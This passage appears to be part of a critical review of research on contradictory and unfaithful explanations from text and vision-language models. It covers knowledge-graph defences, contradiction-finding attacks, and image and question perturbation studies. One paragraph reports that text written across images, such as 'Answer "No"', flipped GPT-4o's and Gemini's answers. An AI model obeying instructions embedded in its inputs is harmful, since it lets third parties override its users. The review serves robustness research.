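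An explanation can agree with its own answer and still contradict another explanation. In the example of the dog and the husky, each explanation fits its answer, but the two explanations contradict each other. A procedure that refines each answer and its explanation until they agree would have nothing to correct here, because it never compares the two questions. It could even make matters worse, because if the first draft of an answer is wrong, the explanation will justify it and the next draft of the answer will build on that justification.

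Baby and Koshy also say that KICNLE struggles with adversarial inputs, but they cite no experiment for this. They add that its repeated rounds make it slower than models that generate everything in one pass.

*KAM-CoT* (Mondal, Modi and colleagues, 2024) measures more clearly what ConceptNet contributes. Its model answers multiple-choice school science questions, many with pictures, and writes a rationale before each answer. A program finds the ConceptNet entries that occur in the question and answer choices, adds entries that connect them through at most two intermediate steps, and keeps up to 200 entries. For a question about which direction a girl pushes a piñata, the result includes the triplet (push, RelatedTo, away).

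Adding this graph to an otherwise identical model raised accuracy from 87.74% to 92.62%, although the component that reads the graph also made the model somewhat larger. The rationales' ROUGE-L overlap with the references rose from 97.27 to 98.34, with almost no room for improvement to begin with. Mondal and colleagues say the graph also reduces hallucinations (plausible but incorrect reasoning), but they report only accuracy and ROUGE-L.

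In shorter training runs, KAM-CoT's accuracy rose from 88.66% with 50 knowledge entries to 89.51% with 200. RExC did better when it discarded snippets, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because KAM-CoT's program has already pruned the graph to entries connected with the question, and the model then learns how much weight to give each one. The task is also unusually favourable because ConceptNet stores the kind of general fact it requires, such as whether a push moves something away.

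### ReRe: borrowing from solved examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Natural Language Reasoning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (2024) presents ReRe, a model that uses solved examples rather than commonsense facts. Its external memory holds questions from VQA-X, each with its image, correct answer and a human explanation. When ReRe receives a new question, it searches this memory for similar cases.

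To compare them, it uses CLIP, a model that turns both images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, so that one can measure how well a sentence fits a picture. The similarity score has two parts:

score = cos(new question, stored question) + cos(new image, stored explanation)

The cosine is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. ReRe compares the questions to find cases of the same type and on the same subject, and compares the new image with the stored explanation to find cases whose reasoning might apply to the new picture. It takes the ten cases with the highest scores, averages their answer vectors and their explanation vectors separately, and feeds both averages into extra layers of a small GPT-2. The output has the same form as NLX-GPT's.

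ReRe's gains over NLX-GPT were small. Accuracy on VQA-X rose from 83.1% to 83.7%, a difference of about a dozen of the roughly 1,900 test questions. BLEU-4 rose from 28.5 to 29.2 and CIDEr from 110.6 to 113.4. When ReRe compared the new image with stored images instead of stored explanations, its accuracy was 83.0%, no better than NLX-GPT's. The experiments did not test ReRe without its memory, so NLX-GPT is the closest available comparison, but the two models also differ in other details.

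The researchers also tested how well ReRe would do with ideal retrieval. They used the correct answer and the human explanation of each test question to find the closest stored cases, which is of course impossible in real use. With ideal explanations, BLEU-4 rose to 36.4, but accuracy hardly moved, at 83.84%. With ideal answers and explanations together, accuracy jumped to 94.10%. (The paper's table caption describes the first condition as using only answers, but its label and its scores both point to explanations.)

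They conclude that the added layers are enough for the model to gain reasoning from what it retrieves. A simpler explanation is that the model copies the retrieved answers. If the researchers pick stored cases because their answers match the correct one, a model that repeats those answers will do very well without reasoning about the picture. Such a model would presumably repeat wrong answers too.

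ReRe's memory also adds a new way for the wording of a question to affect the explanation. Half of the similarity score depends on the question, so asking about a husky instead of an animal can retrieve different cases for the same photograph. The explanations in those cases were written for other photographs. One set might mostly say that there is a dog and the other that there is none, and each explanation would be true of its own photograph.

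## ConceptNet used for both attack and defence in text models, 2023

By 2022 the four designers of RExC had shown that commonsense knowledge can improve a model's answers and explanations, but they had not tested whether it also stops a model from contradicting itself. All four then joined Myeongjun Jang to study that question. Jang and colleagues used ConceptNet first to write contradictions for a faster attack, eKnowIA, and then to supply facts for a defence, KNOW. They tested both on text-only models.

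ConceptNet is large but uneven. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 8 million nodes and over 21 million links between them, sorted into 36 core relations such as IsA, HasA and UsedFor. About 18 million of the links come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Many of the everyday facts, such as a wheel being part of a car, come from volunteers and online games designed to collect common knowledge. A node usually stands for a word rather than one of its meanings, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share a node.

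### Three rules for writing contradictions

eKnowIA follows the same steps as the original attack by Camburu and colleagues. A reverse model still proposes new inputs, and the program still records a contradiction only if the model's new explanation exactly matches a sentence on a prepared list. The difference is in how the program writes that list. Three general rules replace the templates that researchers had to compile for each dataset:

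- **Negation.** The program removes a "not" or adds one. It adds one only to sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B", where the result is likely to be grammatical. "A dirt bike is a motorbike" becomes "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."
- **Antonyms.** It replaces one adjective or adverb with an opposite from ConceptNet. "Hussars are professional riders" becomes "Hussars are amateur riders."
- **Unrelated nouns.** It replaces the last word of the sentence, if that is a noun, with one that ConceptNet links to it by DistinctFrom or Antonym. "A water buffalo is an animal" becomes "A water buffalo is a plant."

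The program changes one adjective or adverb at a time because two changes could cancel each other out. It does not change nouns in the middle of a sentence because the software that identifies parts of speech sometimes made mistakes there.

WT5-base, a text model with 220 million parameters, generated all six of these sentences. It gave the two explanations about hussars for the same premise, paired with the hypotheses "There are professional riders at a ceremony" and "Two amateur riders are riding horses", and labelled both as entailments. The old templates borrowed phrases typical of a different label. Replacing single words can also uncover contradictions between explanations for the same label.

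### Fewer candidates and more contradictions

Jang and colleagues compared the two attacks on WT5-base only, because the original attack was too slow to run on every model. They used e-SNLI and Cos-E, a set of commonsense questions with three answer choices each. In e-SNLI, the premise was the context part and the hypothesis was the variable part, as before. In Cos-E, the context part was the question with its correct answer, and the attack could change the two wrong answers.

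| Dataset | Attack | Time | Candidate contradictions | Contradictions found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Original | 10 days | 24 million | 384 | 2.19% |
| e-SNLI | eKnowIA | 40 minutes | 88,000 | 1,494 | 12.88% |
| Cos-E | Original | 2.5 days | 5 million | 5 | 0.32% |
| Cos-E | eKnowIA | 5 minutes | 11,000 | 13 | 0.95% |

On e-SNLI, eKnowIA was 360 times as fast as the original attack. Nearly all of the speedup came from trying fewer candidate sentences, about nine per test instance instead of about 2,400. About one in 60 of its candidates led to a contradiction, compared with one in 62,500 for the original attack.

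As in the 2020 study, some of the new hypotheses were unnatural. The researchers read 50 for each model, judged 81.5% natural on average, and scaled the e-SNLI results down accordingly.

### False alarms

Two sentences that the rules treat as contradictory may both be true. For example, ConceptNet lists "man" as an antonym of "person", so the noun rule would turn "A doctor is a person" into "A doctor is a man." Jang and colleagues read a random sample of 3,000 detected contradictions to find such errors and made the program ignore the triplets that caused them. They mention eight such triplets and print seven, including (woman, Antonym, person) and (flower, DistinctFrom, plant). They also discarded pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, since "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike" can both be true.

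Some false alarms probably remained. One published pair is "Some dogs implies multiple dogs" and "Some dogs implies not many dogs", which can both be true of three dogs. In another pair, a stove heats the room in one explanation and "the outside" in the other, which is implausible but not strictly contradictory. Jang and colleagues do not estimate how many of the remaining pairs were real contradictions, so the 12.88% may be somewhat too high. The exact-match rule lowers the figure, since it still misses reworded contradictions.

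### KNOW: one fact for each thing in the context

The defence adds facts to the input before the model answers. One of the published examples has a premise about a man riding a dirt bike through the air in the desert. KNOW works as follows:

1. Find the entities in the context part, here "dirt bike", "desert" and "air".
2. Retrieve every ConceptNet triplet that contains one of them.
3. Score the triplets and keep the best one for each entity. The program chose (dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle), (desert, MannerOf, leave) and (air, HasA, oxygen).
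4. Turn these into plain sentences with ready-made templates, such as "is a" for IsA, and append them to the input after the word "Context:".

Without the added facts, WT5-base explained one hypothesis with "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and a slightly reworded one with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." With the facts, it labelled both hypotheses as entailments and explained both with "A dirt bike is a motorbike."

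Only one of the three facts was relevant. The fact (desert, MannerOf, leave) is about the verb "to desert", and the program retrieved it because ConceptNet does not distinguish the verb from the noun.

In this example both hypotheses came with the same facts, because the facts depended only on the premise, which the attack can't change. That seems a sensible defence against contradictions, since the model always starts from the same background information. On Cos-E, however, an attacker who changes the answer choices can apparently also change which facts the model receives. In a question about what would kill you first on the surface of the sun, the choices include heat and light. The program retrieved a fact about each, although at most one of them can be the correct answer and therefore belong to the context. When the attack replaced the choice "life on earth" with "darkness", the fact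 about light changed from (light, IsA, energy) to (light, Antonym, dark).

### How the score favours rare relations

Jang and colleagues took their scoring formula from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*, who had taken it from an earlier system. The score of a triplet is

s = w × N / N_r

where w is the weight that ConceptNet gives the triplet, N is the number of triplets retrieved, and N_r is the number of those that have the same relation.

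Suppose a premise mentions a kite and ConceptNet returns 20 triplets, 14 with the relation RelatedTo, 5 with UsedFor and 1 with HasA. (The numbers are invented.) The best triplet for each relation might be:

| Triplet | w | N_r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (kite, RelatedTo, wind) | 4 | 14 | 4 × 20 / 14 = 5.7 |
| (kite, UsedFor, flying) | 3 | 5 | 3 × 20 / 5 = 12 |
| (kite, HasA, tail) | 1 | 1 | 1 × 20 / 1 = 20 |

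The fact about the tail wins, although it has the lowest weight. N is the same for every triplet of the entity, so it has no effect on their order, and the ranking depends only on w / N_r. To beat the tail, the fact about wind would need a weight above 14. (KNOW's paper prints a slightly different sum for N, but for the same reason that makes no difference to the choice.)

The formula has no term for relevance to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the kite is in the air, the fact about flying would be the most useful, but the program would still append the one about the tail.

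The weights are also a rough guide. Liu (2015), in *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, asked ConceptNet's mailing list how they are calculated. Speer, ConceptNet's developer, told another user in the same thread in 2016 that a triplet's weight is the sum of the weights from all the sources that support it. Each source's weights were set ad hoc in the program that imports it. In 2018 another participant found that triplets from one online game had weights between 0.1 and 15.4, while those from Wiktionary typically started at 0.25 or 1. A high weight can therefore mean that many people agreed on a fact or just that it came from a source with a higher range of weights.

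This helps explain some of KNOW's odder choices. For a premise about a family whose feet are in the ocean, it selected (feet, HasA, fingerprints). In ConceptNet 5.8, the entry for *feet* lists more than twenty words under RelatedTo but only four facts under HasA, three about who has feet and one about feet having "patern marks called footprints". The fingerprints triplet is not in that version, so its exact score is unknown, but with equal weights a HasA fact would score at least five times as high as a RelatedTo fact. A few other relations in the entry are even rarer than HasA, and rarity does not always decide which triplet is selected. KNOW also selected (snow, RelatedTo, water) and (sand, RelatedTo, rock), presumably because their weights were high.

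Xu and colleagues had used the formula more cautiously. When answering multiple-choice questions, they ignored the score whenever ConceptNet directly linked a concept in the question to one in the answer, and used that link instead. They also allowed only ten relations, because they considered many of the others weak. KNOW's published examples include four relations outside those ten: HasA, RelatedTo, MannerOf and DistinctFrom.

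Even then, the benefit of a triplet depended on the dataset. Adding one raised accuracy from 78.9% to 82.0% on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, accuracy stayed at 80.0%. Cos-E takes its questions from CommonsenseQA, so it also favours a defence based on ConceptNet.

### Success rates before and after

Jang and colleagues added KNOW to WT5-base and to two other models, NILE for e-SNLI and CAGE for Cos-E, and ran eKnowIA again.

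| Model and dataset | Success rate without KNOW | With KNOW | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | 23% |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | 11% |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | 74% |
| WT5-base, Cos-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | 12% |

The rate fell in all four cases, but the largest relative fall is based on very few contradictions. The Cos-E rates are consistent with a test set of 950 questions, the size of the validation set the researchers used. At that size, the number of questions with contradictory explanations fell from four to one for CAGE and from nine to eight for WT5-base.

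The paper marks both of these changes as statistically significant, but not the fall for WT5-base on e-SNLI, which amounts to about 140 test instances. It does not say exactly what the significance test compared, and it's hard to see how a difference of one question in 950 could be significant.

The e-SNLI results are more informative, but they depend on the correction for unnatural hypotheses. For WT5-base, the researchers judged 84% of the sampled hypotheses natural without KNOW and 82% with it. Undoing the correction gives success rates of about 15.3% and 14.0%, a fall of 9% instead of 11%. Each sample had 50 hypotheses, so either share judged natural could easily be off by ten points, and the true fall might be close to zero or about twice as large. For NILE, the share was 80% with and without KNOW, and the fall of 23% is more convincing. The defence probably helped a little on e-SNLI,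 but most of the contradictions remained.

### The claim that KNOW defended 58% of attacked examples

Jang and colleagues also describe the result much more favourably. They say that the models with KNOW defended against 58% of the examples that eKnowIA had successfully attacked, and that, on average, 20% of the examples on which these models were inconsistent were new.

These percentages have different denominators. Of the instances on which the original model contradicted itself, 58% were defended, meaning that the attack found no contradiction for them once KNOW was added. Of the instances on which the model with KNOW contradicts itself, 20% are new, meaning that the attack had found no contradiction for them in the original model. The success rate is a share of all test instances, and it reflects both the contradictions that KNOW removed and the new ones that partly offset them.

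Together, the first two figures imply that the success rate should have fallen by just under half. If the original model contradicted itself on 100 instances and KNOW defends 58, then 42 remain. If 20% of the contradictions found with KNOW are new, those 42 make up the other 80%, and the total is 42 / 0.8 = 52.5.

The success rate fell by 11% for WT5-base on e-SNLI, which accounts for most of the contradictions in the study. If KNOW had defended 58% of the original contradictions, the remaining 42% would give a success rate of 5.4%. The actual rate was 11.45%, so more than half of the contradictions found after the defence would have to be new. If only 20% of them were new, KNOW defended about 29% of the original ones.

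Averaging over the models doesn't solve the problem. If the four comparisons count equally, CAGE's improvement from four questions to one affects the average as much as results on thousands of e-SNLI instances. Even then, the average fall is 30%. If new contradictions average 20%, the average share defended could be at most about 48%, however the new contradictions are distributed among the models.

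The researchers may have counted something else for the two percentages, such as pairs of explanations. For WT5-base on e-SNLI, the share of candidate sentences that led to a contradiction fell by 30%, from 1.70% to 1.19%, which is closer. But they define a defended example in terms of instances. The success rates are safer to rely on because the paper defines them exactly and gives one for each model.

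### Answers and explanations did not get worse

The models do not seem to have avoided contradictions by giving vague explanations. Accuracy rose in all four cases, by between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points. The e-ViL ratings rose from 0.80 to 0.82 for NILE, from 0.43 to 0.44 for CAGE, from 0.76 to 0.80 for WT5-base on e-SNLI, and from 0.55 to 0.56 for WT5-base on Cos-E.

For these ratings, three annotators judged each of 200 explanations per model. At first many annotators simply ticked "yes", and on Cos-E they agreed with each other barely more often than chance. The researchers then hid two examples with obvious answers in every batch of ten and threw out any batch where the annotator got one wrong. Agreement on Cos-E rose from 0.06 to 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings are still noisy, but they show no sign that KNOW did any harm.

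### Why a fact about cats might help with a bird

In another published example, the premise is "A dog standing near snow looking at water." NILE's explanation for one hypothesis about a bird was "A dog is not a bird", but for another, "A bird is near water", it was "A dog is a bird." The most useful fact would be that a dog is distinct from a bird, but ConceptNet has no such triplet. KNOW supplied (dog, DistinctFrom, cat) and (snow, RelatedTo, water) instead, and the contradiction still disappeared. For the second hypothesis, the model now predicted the neutral label, with the explanation that a dog looking at water does not imply that a bird is near it.

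Jang and colleagues think the model inferred from the fact about cats that dogs differ from other animals. This is possible, but the new explanation doesn't compare dogs with birds. It only states that the premise mentions no bird near the water. Any extra text in the input can change what a model generates, and even a small change in wording can make the attack fail because it requires an exact match. An unrelated sentence, such as one about the weather, might therefore have had the same effect.

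One could test this by appending random facts and checking whether the success rate falls just as much. Jang and colleagues report no such test, and studies of other models suggest that it is needed. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took several language models that receive facts from a knowledge graph and replaced the matching facts with random ones, in both training and testing. This made almost no difference across 12 datasets. One of the models, ERNIE, scored 75.33 with matching facts, 75.37 with random facts and 75.07 with random numbers in place of facts when assigning types to the people and things named in a text. A comparable model with no added knowledge scored 73.56. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treated the facts as noise, and that a little noise during training made them more robust. Matching facts did work better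 than random ones when they used a smaller, cleaned-up graph of concepts.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) had found something similar in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They altered knowledge graphs until the contents differed greatly from the originals, and models that used the altered graphs performed about as well as before.

Neither study measured contradictions, and the models were of different kinds, so the results don't show that KNOW's facts were useless. The added fact in the dirt bike example plausibly helped, since it is almost exactly what the model had denied. But without a test on random facts, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the facts' content.

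### Using the same source for attack and defence

Another possible objection to the experiment is that eKnowIA takes its opposites from ConceptNet, which is also the source of KNOW's facts. If KNOW appended the same triplets that the attack used, it would be giving the model the answers to this test, and the improvement might not carry over to contradictions from other sources.

Jang and colleagues checked for this leakage by counting the triplets that appeared in both the attack and the defence. On e-SNLI, the attack on the models with KNOW reused only 0.3% of the triplets, and on Cos-E it reused none. Direct copying therefore can't explain much of the improvement. The low overlap is partly expected, because the attack uses only two of ConceptNet's relations and its negation rule uses no triplets.

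The check does not show how well KNOW would work against a different attack. The researchers did not test the defended models against the original attack or one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could, for instance, look for premises whose best-scoring facts are irrelevant.

### Contradictions that remained and new ones

The family with their feet in the ocean is one of the cases that KNOW failed to defend. Given the hypothesis "A family is at the beach", WT5-base generated the explanation that waves lapping at their feet imply that they are at the beach. Given "The family is not at the beach", it generated the explanation that the same waves imply that they are not. It labelled both hypotheses as entailments. The fact about fingerprints did not help, and a better one might not have either. In both cases the model seems to have copied the hypothesis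 into a stock phrase, "X implies that Y", regardless of whether the hypothesis was true.

The pair about some dogs being "multiple" or "not many" also survived the defence. The premise was about dogs on a deserted beach, and the added fact was (dog, DistinctFrom, cat), as in the bird example. The number of dogs mattered here, but the formula does not account for it.

In other cases the contradiction appeared only after the researchers had added KNOW. In one example, the premise was that a collie is standing on a sandy area. WT5-base with KNOW explained one hypothesis with "A sandy area is made of sand" and another with "A sandy area is made of stone." The program had appended (sand, RelatedTo, rock). Jang and colleagues say that such facts confused the model because they had little relevance. That may be right, but the model could also have taken "stone" from the second hypothesis, which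 was "The collie is standing on stone."

RelatedTo is a particularly risky relation for this purpose because it links two words without specifying how they are related. Given "sand is related to rock", a model could treat sand and rock as the same thing.

### Training for consistency instead

Training can also make explanations more consistent without adding facts from a knowledge base, as in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's opening example, a model answers that sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", and then says that penguins can't. The researchers had one language model write follow-up questions to an explanation and another answer them in agreement with it. They then trained LLaMA-2 13B, a general language model, on the results.

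They measured how often the model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader would expect from its first explanation. The match rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. This test didn't involve an attack, so the figures aren't comparable with eKnowIA's success rates.

The method also has a weakness, because an answer can be consistent with an earlier explanation and still be false. In the paper's illustration, the consistent follow-up is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". Accuracy rose slightly on average, but when LLaMA-2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%. External knowledge could in principle correct the original mistake that all birds can fly.

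Work on text in 2026 has mostly examined whether a model's explanations match its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models so that, for example, their descriptions of which requests they refuse match the requests they do refuse. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) tests for this kind of agreement by altering the input or the reasoning.

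### What changes when the context is an image

KNOW looks up words from the context, which in e-SNLI is a sentence. When the context is a photograph, there are no words to look up, so a program would first have to recognise what is in the picture. If it mistook a dog for a cat, KNOW would add facts about cats. KNOW could take words from the question instead, but the question is the part an attacker can change, so two versions of it could bring in different facts about the same photograph.

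ConceptNet's general facts are also less useful against contradictions about what a particular picture shows. Yeh and colleagues adapted the idea to images in 2025, replacing ConceptNet with statements written by a language model. This avoids the problem of missing entries, but not the difficulty with contradictions about a particular picture.

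## Attacks on visual explanations: changed words and removed objects, 2025–2026

In August 2025, Yeh and colleagues published two attacks on visual explanations. One swaps words in the question, and the other removes an object from the photograph. Both make this small change first and then score the model's new answer and explanation, whereas the attacks on text models started from a contradiction and searched for an input that would produce it.

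Both attacks targeted DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 that NLX-GPT also uses. CLIP supplied it with vectors representing the image. The researchers mention two widely used models in their abstract, but they name only DistilGPT2 in the experiments and give one set of scores for each dataset. The two models may be versions of DistilGPT2 trained separately on VQA-X and A-OKVQA.

### Swapping words in the question

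The text attack uses an existing method called BERT-Attack:

1. A masked language model, which has learned to fill gaps in sentences, proposes substitutes for words in the question.
2. The program combines the substitutes into complete questions and ranks these by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to the masked model. The most natural-sounding questions come first.
3. A sentence encoder converts the original question and each candidate into vectors. If the cosine between the two is below 0.8, the program drops the candidate.

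Every question that passes this filter counts as an adversarial example. Unlike eKnowIA, the procedure does not check whether the new explanation contradicts another one.

In the skier example, the attack replaced "wearing" with "using". People use goggles by wearing them, so the question still means much the same, and the new answer about taking photographs is clearly wrong.

In a less clear example, the photograph shows people gathered in costume, and the human answer to "Is this at an event?" is yes. The attack changed "event" to "invitational", and the model answered no, with the explanation "There are no people in the picture." Yeh and colleagues present this as a failure, but an invitational is usually a sports competition open only to invited participants. A crowd in costume doesn't suggest one, so "no" is arguably the right answer to the new question.

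The explanation is false whichever question one asks. It also contradicts an explanation from a simpler comparison attack, which only makes one noun plural. When asked "Is this at an events?", the model answered yes and mentioned people dressed up and talking on cell phones. Both explanations are about the same photograph, so they are inconsistent even by the strict 2019 definition.

The similarity filter can't rule out such changes of meaning, because two short questions that differ in one word can easily score above 0.8 even if the right answer depends on that word. Camburu et al. and Jang et al. had read samples of the inputs their attacks produced, but Yeh et al. report no similar check that the altered questions kept their meaning.

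The new outputs were scored against the human explanations for the original questions. Compared with the plural attack, the word swaps lowered BLEU-2 by 4% on VQA-X and METEOR by 1.9% on A-OKVQA. These effects are small, and questions whose right answer had changed could account for part of them.

### Removing an object from the photograph

The image attack is the more original of the two. Its aim is to remove something that matters to the explanation but not to the answer. For each photograph, the program compares three sets of objects: those in the image (I), those that the question or answer mentions (QA), and those that the explanation in the dataset mentions (E). The candidates for removal are

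E ∩ (I \ QA),

meaning objects that the explanation names and the image contains, but that neither the question nor the answer mentions.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man, a surfboard and a dog. The question is "Is the man at the beach?", the answer is yes, and the human explanation is "He is standing beside a surfboard on the sand." The program removes the surfboard because the explanation mentions it and the question doesn't. It keeps the man because the question mentions him, and the dog because the explanation doesn't mention it. If several objects qualify for removal, the program picks the most frequent one. An image generator then fills the gap with plausible background.

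The photographs in both datasets come from COCO, a collection in which people have marked objects from 80 categories. The researchers compiled a list that maps everyday words to these categories, so that "taxi" and "SUV" both count as cars.

In one published example, the picture shows a dog in a small pond, and the question is "Is this the ocean?" The model correctly answered no, citing the dog in the water. After the attack removed the dog, the model answered yes. This is a real error, because the water had not changed. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the model relied on a superficial association, which seems right, since dogs also swim in the sea.

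The same result also suggests that the first explanation was faithful. It cited the dog, and the model's answer changed when the dog was removed, so the dog probably influenced the decision. The fault was in the decision, and a better explanation would not have fixed it.

In another example, the question is "Is this an old photo?" and the correct answer is no. Under the two comparison attacks, the model cited the man's modern clothing. When the third attack removed the people, the model still answered no but explained, "It is in black and white." The picture is in colour, and black and white would, if anything, suggest that the photo is old.

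### The image results

Yeh and colleagues compared object removal with two existing attacks, DR and SSP, which leave every object in place but slightly alter the pixels to disrupt the features a model extracts from them. They graded the responses for correctness, detail and grasp of context. They used a method that Maaz and colleagues designed for video chatbots, in which a language model compares each response with a reference text and gives it up to 5 points. In the table below, the first figure in each pair covers all explanations and the second covers only those with correct answers.

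| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy (%) | Correctness | Detail | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | DR | 74.1 | 2.79 / 3.03 | 1.90 / 1.97 | 3.11 / 3.26 |
| VQA-X | SSP | 72.6 | 2.72 / 2.98 | 1.88 / 1.97 | 3.01 / 3.19 |
| VQA-X | Object removal | 70.1 | 2.20 / 2.39 | 1.73 / 1.77 | 2.47 / 2.57 |
| A-OKVQA | DR | 36.8 | 2.22 / 3.09 | 1.78 / 2.17 | 2.69 / 3.44 |
| A-OKVQA | SSP | 38.7 | 2.26 / 3.00 | 1.75 / 2.05 | 2.77 / 3.36 |
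| A-OKVQA | Object removal | 33.3 | 1.93 / 2.72 | 1.56 / 1.89 | 2.35 / 3.04 |

Object removal produced the lowest score in every column. The accuracy gap was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the comparison.

The results include no scores for unaltered photographs, so they don't show how much damage each attack did. NLX-GPT, which has a similar design, answers about 83% of VQA-X questions correctly without an attack. Compared with that figure, all three attacks did some harm, but the comparison is rough because the two models may have been trained differently and tested on different questions.

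The comparison with DR and SSP is also confounded, because removing an object changes what the scene contains, whereas altering pixels does not. Removing an object that the explanation doesn't mention would have been a more informative control. If accuracy had fallen just as much, the cause might have been the editing itself, for example blurred patches or leftover shadows. The researchers report average CLIP similarities of 81.7% and 82.1% between the edited and original photographs, but this doesn't show that the edits were clean or that the right answers stayed the same.

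### A correct explanation can lose points

The fall in explanation scores is even harder to interpret, because the attack removes something that the human explanation names. In the surfboard example, "There are waves behind him" could be a true and sensible explanation for the edited picture. It shares no word with the human explanation, so a word-overlap metric would give it almost no credit. A model that ignored the edit and generated "He is standing beside a surfboard on the sand" would get a perfect score for a false statement.

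Yeh and colleagues say that a robust model should describe the modified image accurately. That is the right standard, but they mention no new reference explanations for the modified images, and scores against the old references can't measure whether a model meets it. On VQA-X, object removal lowered ROUGE-L to 43.0, compared with 47.0 for DR and 47.1 for SSP. Some of that drop would occur even if every new explanation were correct.

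The graded scores probably have the same problem. On VQA-X, even among responses with correct answers, correctness fell from 2.98 under SSP to 2.39 under object removal, so the lower scores must come mainly from the explanations. Some explanations, like the one about the black-and-white photograph, were wrong. Others may have lost points for not mentioning the removed object.

None of these scores is a count of contradictions, although the researchers describe lower scores as a loss of consistency. Such a count would be hard to define for the image attack, because the explanations before and after the edit describe different pictures. "There is a surfboard" and "There is no surfboard" are both true, the first of the original photograph and the second of the edited one. A real contradiction would have to concern something the edit did not change, such as whether the photograph is in colour.

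The published examples show that a small model can make serious errors after a minor change, but it is unknown how often this happens or how often it produces contradictory explanations. Yeh and colleagues left larger models, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, to future work.

### Large models also change their answers

Other researchers have since tested much larger models, but often only their answers, not their explanations. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, avoided the "invitational" problem by using changes that should not affect the answer. They had a language model reword each question in ten ways that kept its meaning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for 67% of the items in NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs. In one case it answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?"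 and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

The researchers also moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. Individual shifts changed only 8% and 7% of answers, respectively, so the higher figures partly reflect repeated attempts. Writing an instruction such as 'Answer "No"' across the picture changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of images and Gemini's for 41%. These models are now old, and the test on the two commercial ones used only 560 images.

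A more recent study suggests that rewording remains a problem for specialised models. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems on questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of their answers but had no measurable effect on accuracy, so answers must have improved about as often as they worsened. A model can therefore contradict itself on many questions without becoming less accurate overall.

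In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026) made small pixel changes designed to disrupt the features a model extracts from an image. In many of their tests on LLaVA-1.5, Gemma-4 and the medical model MedGemma, the changes harmed answers about how things are arranged more than answers about which things are present. For one altered picture, LLaVA-1.5 still recognised that there were no cherries or peaches, but it no longer placed a biscuit to the left of a banana. Random noise did not have the same effect, which fits the earlier finding that robustness to noise is weak evidence of robustness to attack.

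### Heat maps can move while the prediction stays the same

Some attacks target explanations in the form of heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly support a prediction. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered images too slightly for a person to notice, aiming to shift CLIP's heat map without changing its prediction. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the heat map highlighted unrelated parts of the scene instead.

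They measured the movement by dividing the area highlighted both before and after the attack by the total area highlighted at either time. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55 for three versions of CLIP, while the predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004. If the highlighted area stays the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that two thirds of it remained in place. On Flickr30k, another collection, the overlap was between 0.73 and 0.87. The highlighted area therefore typically shifted less completely than in the bench example.

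Two heat maps can differ, but they can't contradict each other as two sentences can, because a heat map contains no statement that could be true or false. The result is a reason to distrust heat maps under attack, but it is not evidence about written explanations, which CLIP does not generate.

### Editing the evidence that a model cites

For written explanations, the closest test of large models is in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026). It expands the 2025 test in which a traffic light turned from yellow to green. It resembles the object-removal attack, except that the edit targets evidence from the model's own explanation instead of a human one, and a language model judges whether the new response fits the edited picture.

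In one example, a model identified a tennis racket by its strings. An image editor replaced the strings with a solid, paddle-like surface, and a program checked that the change was mostly confined to the intended area. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

An answer can remain correct after an edit. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still correct. The explanation passes if it relies on the tyres and windscreen, and fails if it still mentions the headlights. Each edit scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation fit the new picture, and 0 otherwise.

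The researchers tested six models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, traffic and spatial relations, with up to two edits per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 0.60, which means it failed about two edits in five. The others ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.57 for GLM-4.6V, a model with 106 billion parameters. Explanations failed more often than answers. After the first edit, Gemini's answers were acceptable 71% of the time and its explanations 61% of the time, compared with 62% and 46% for Gemma3-27B.

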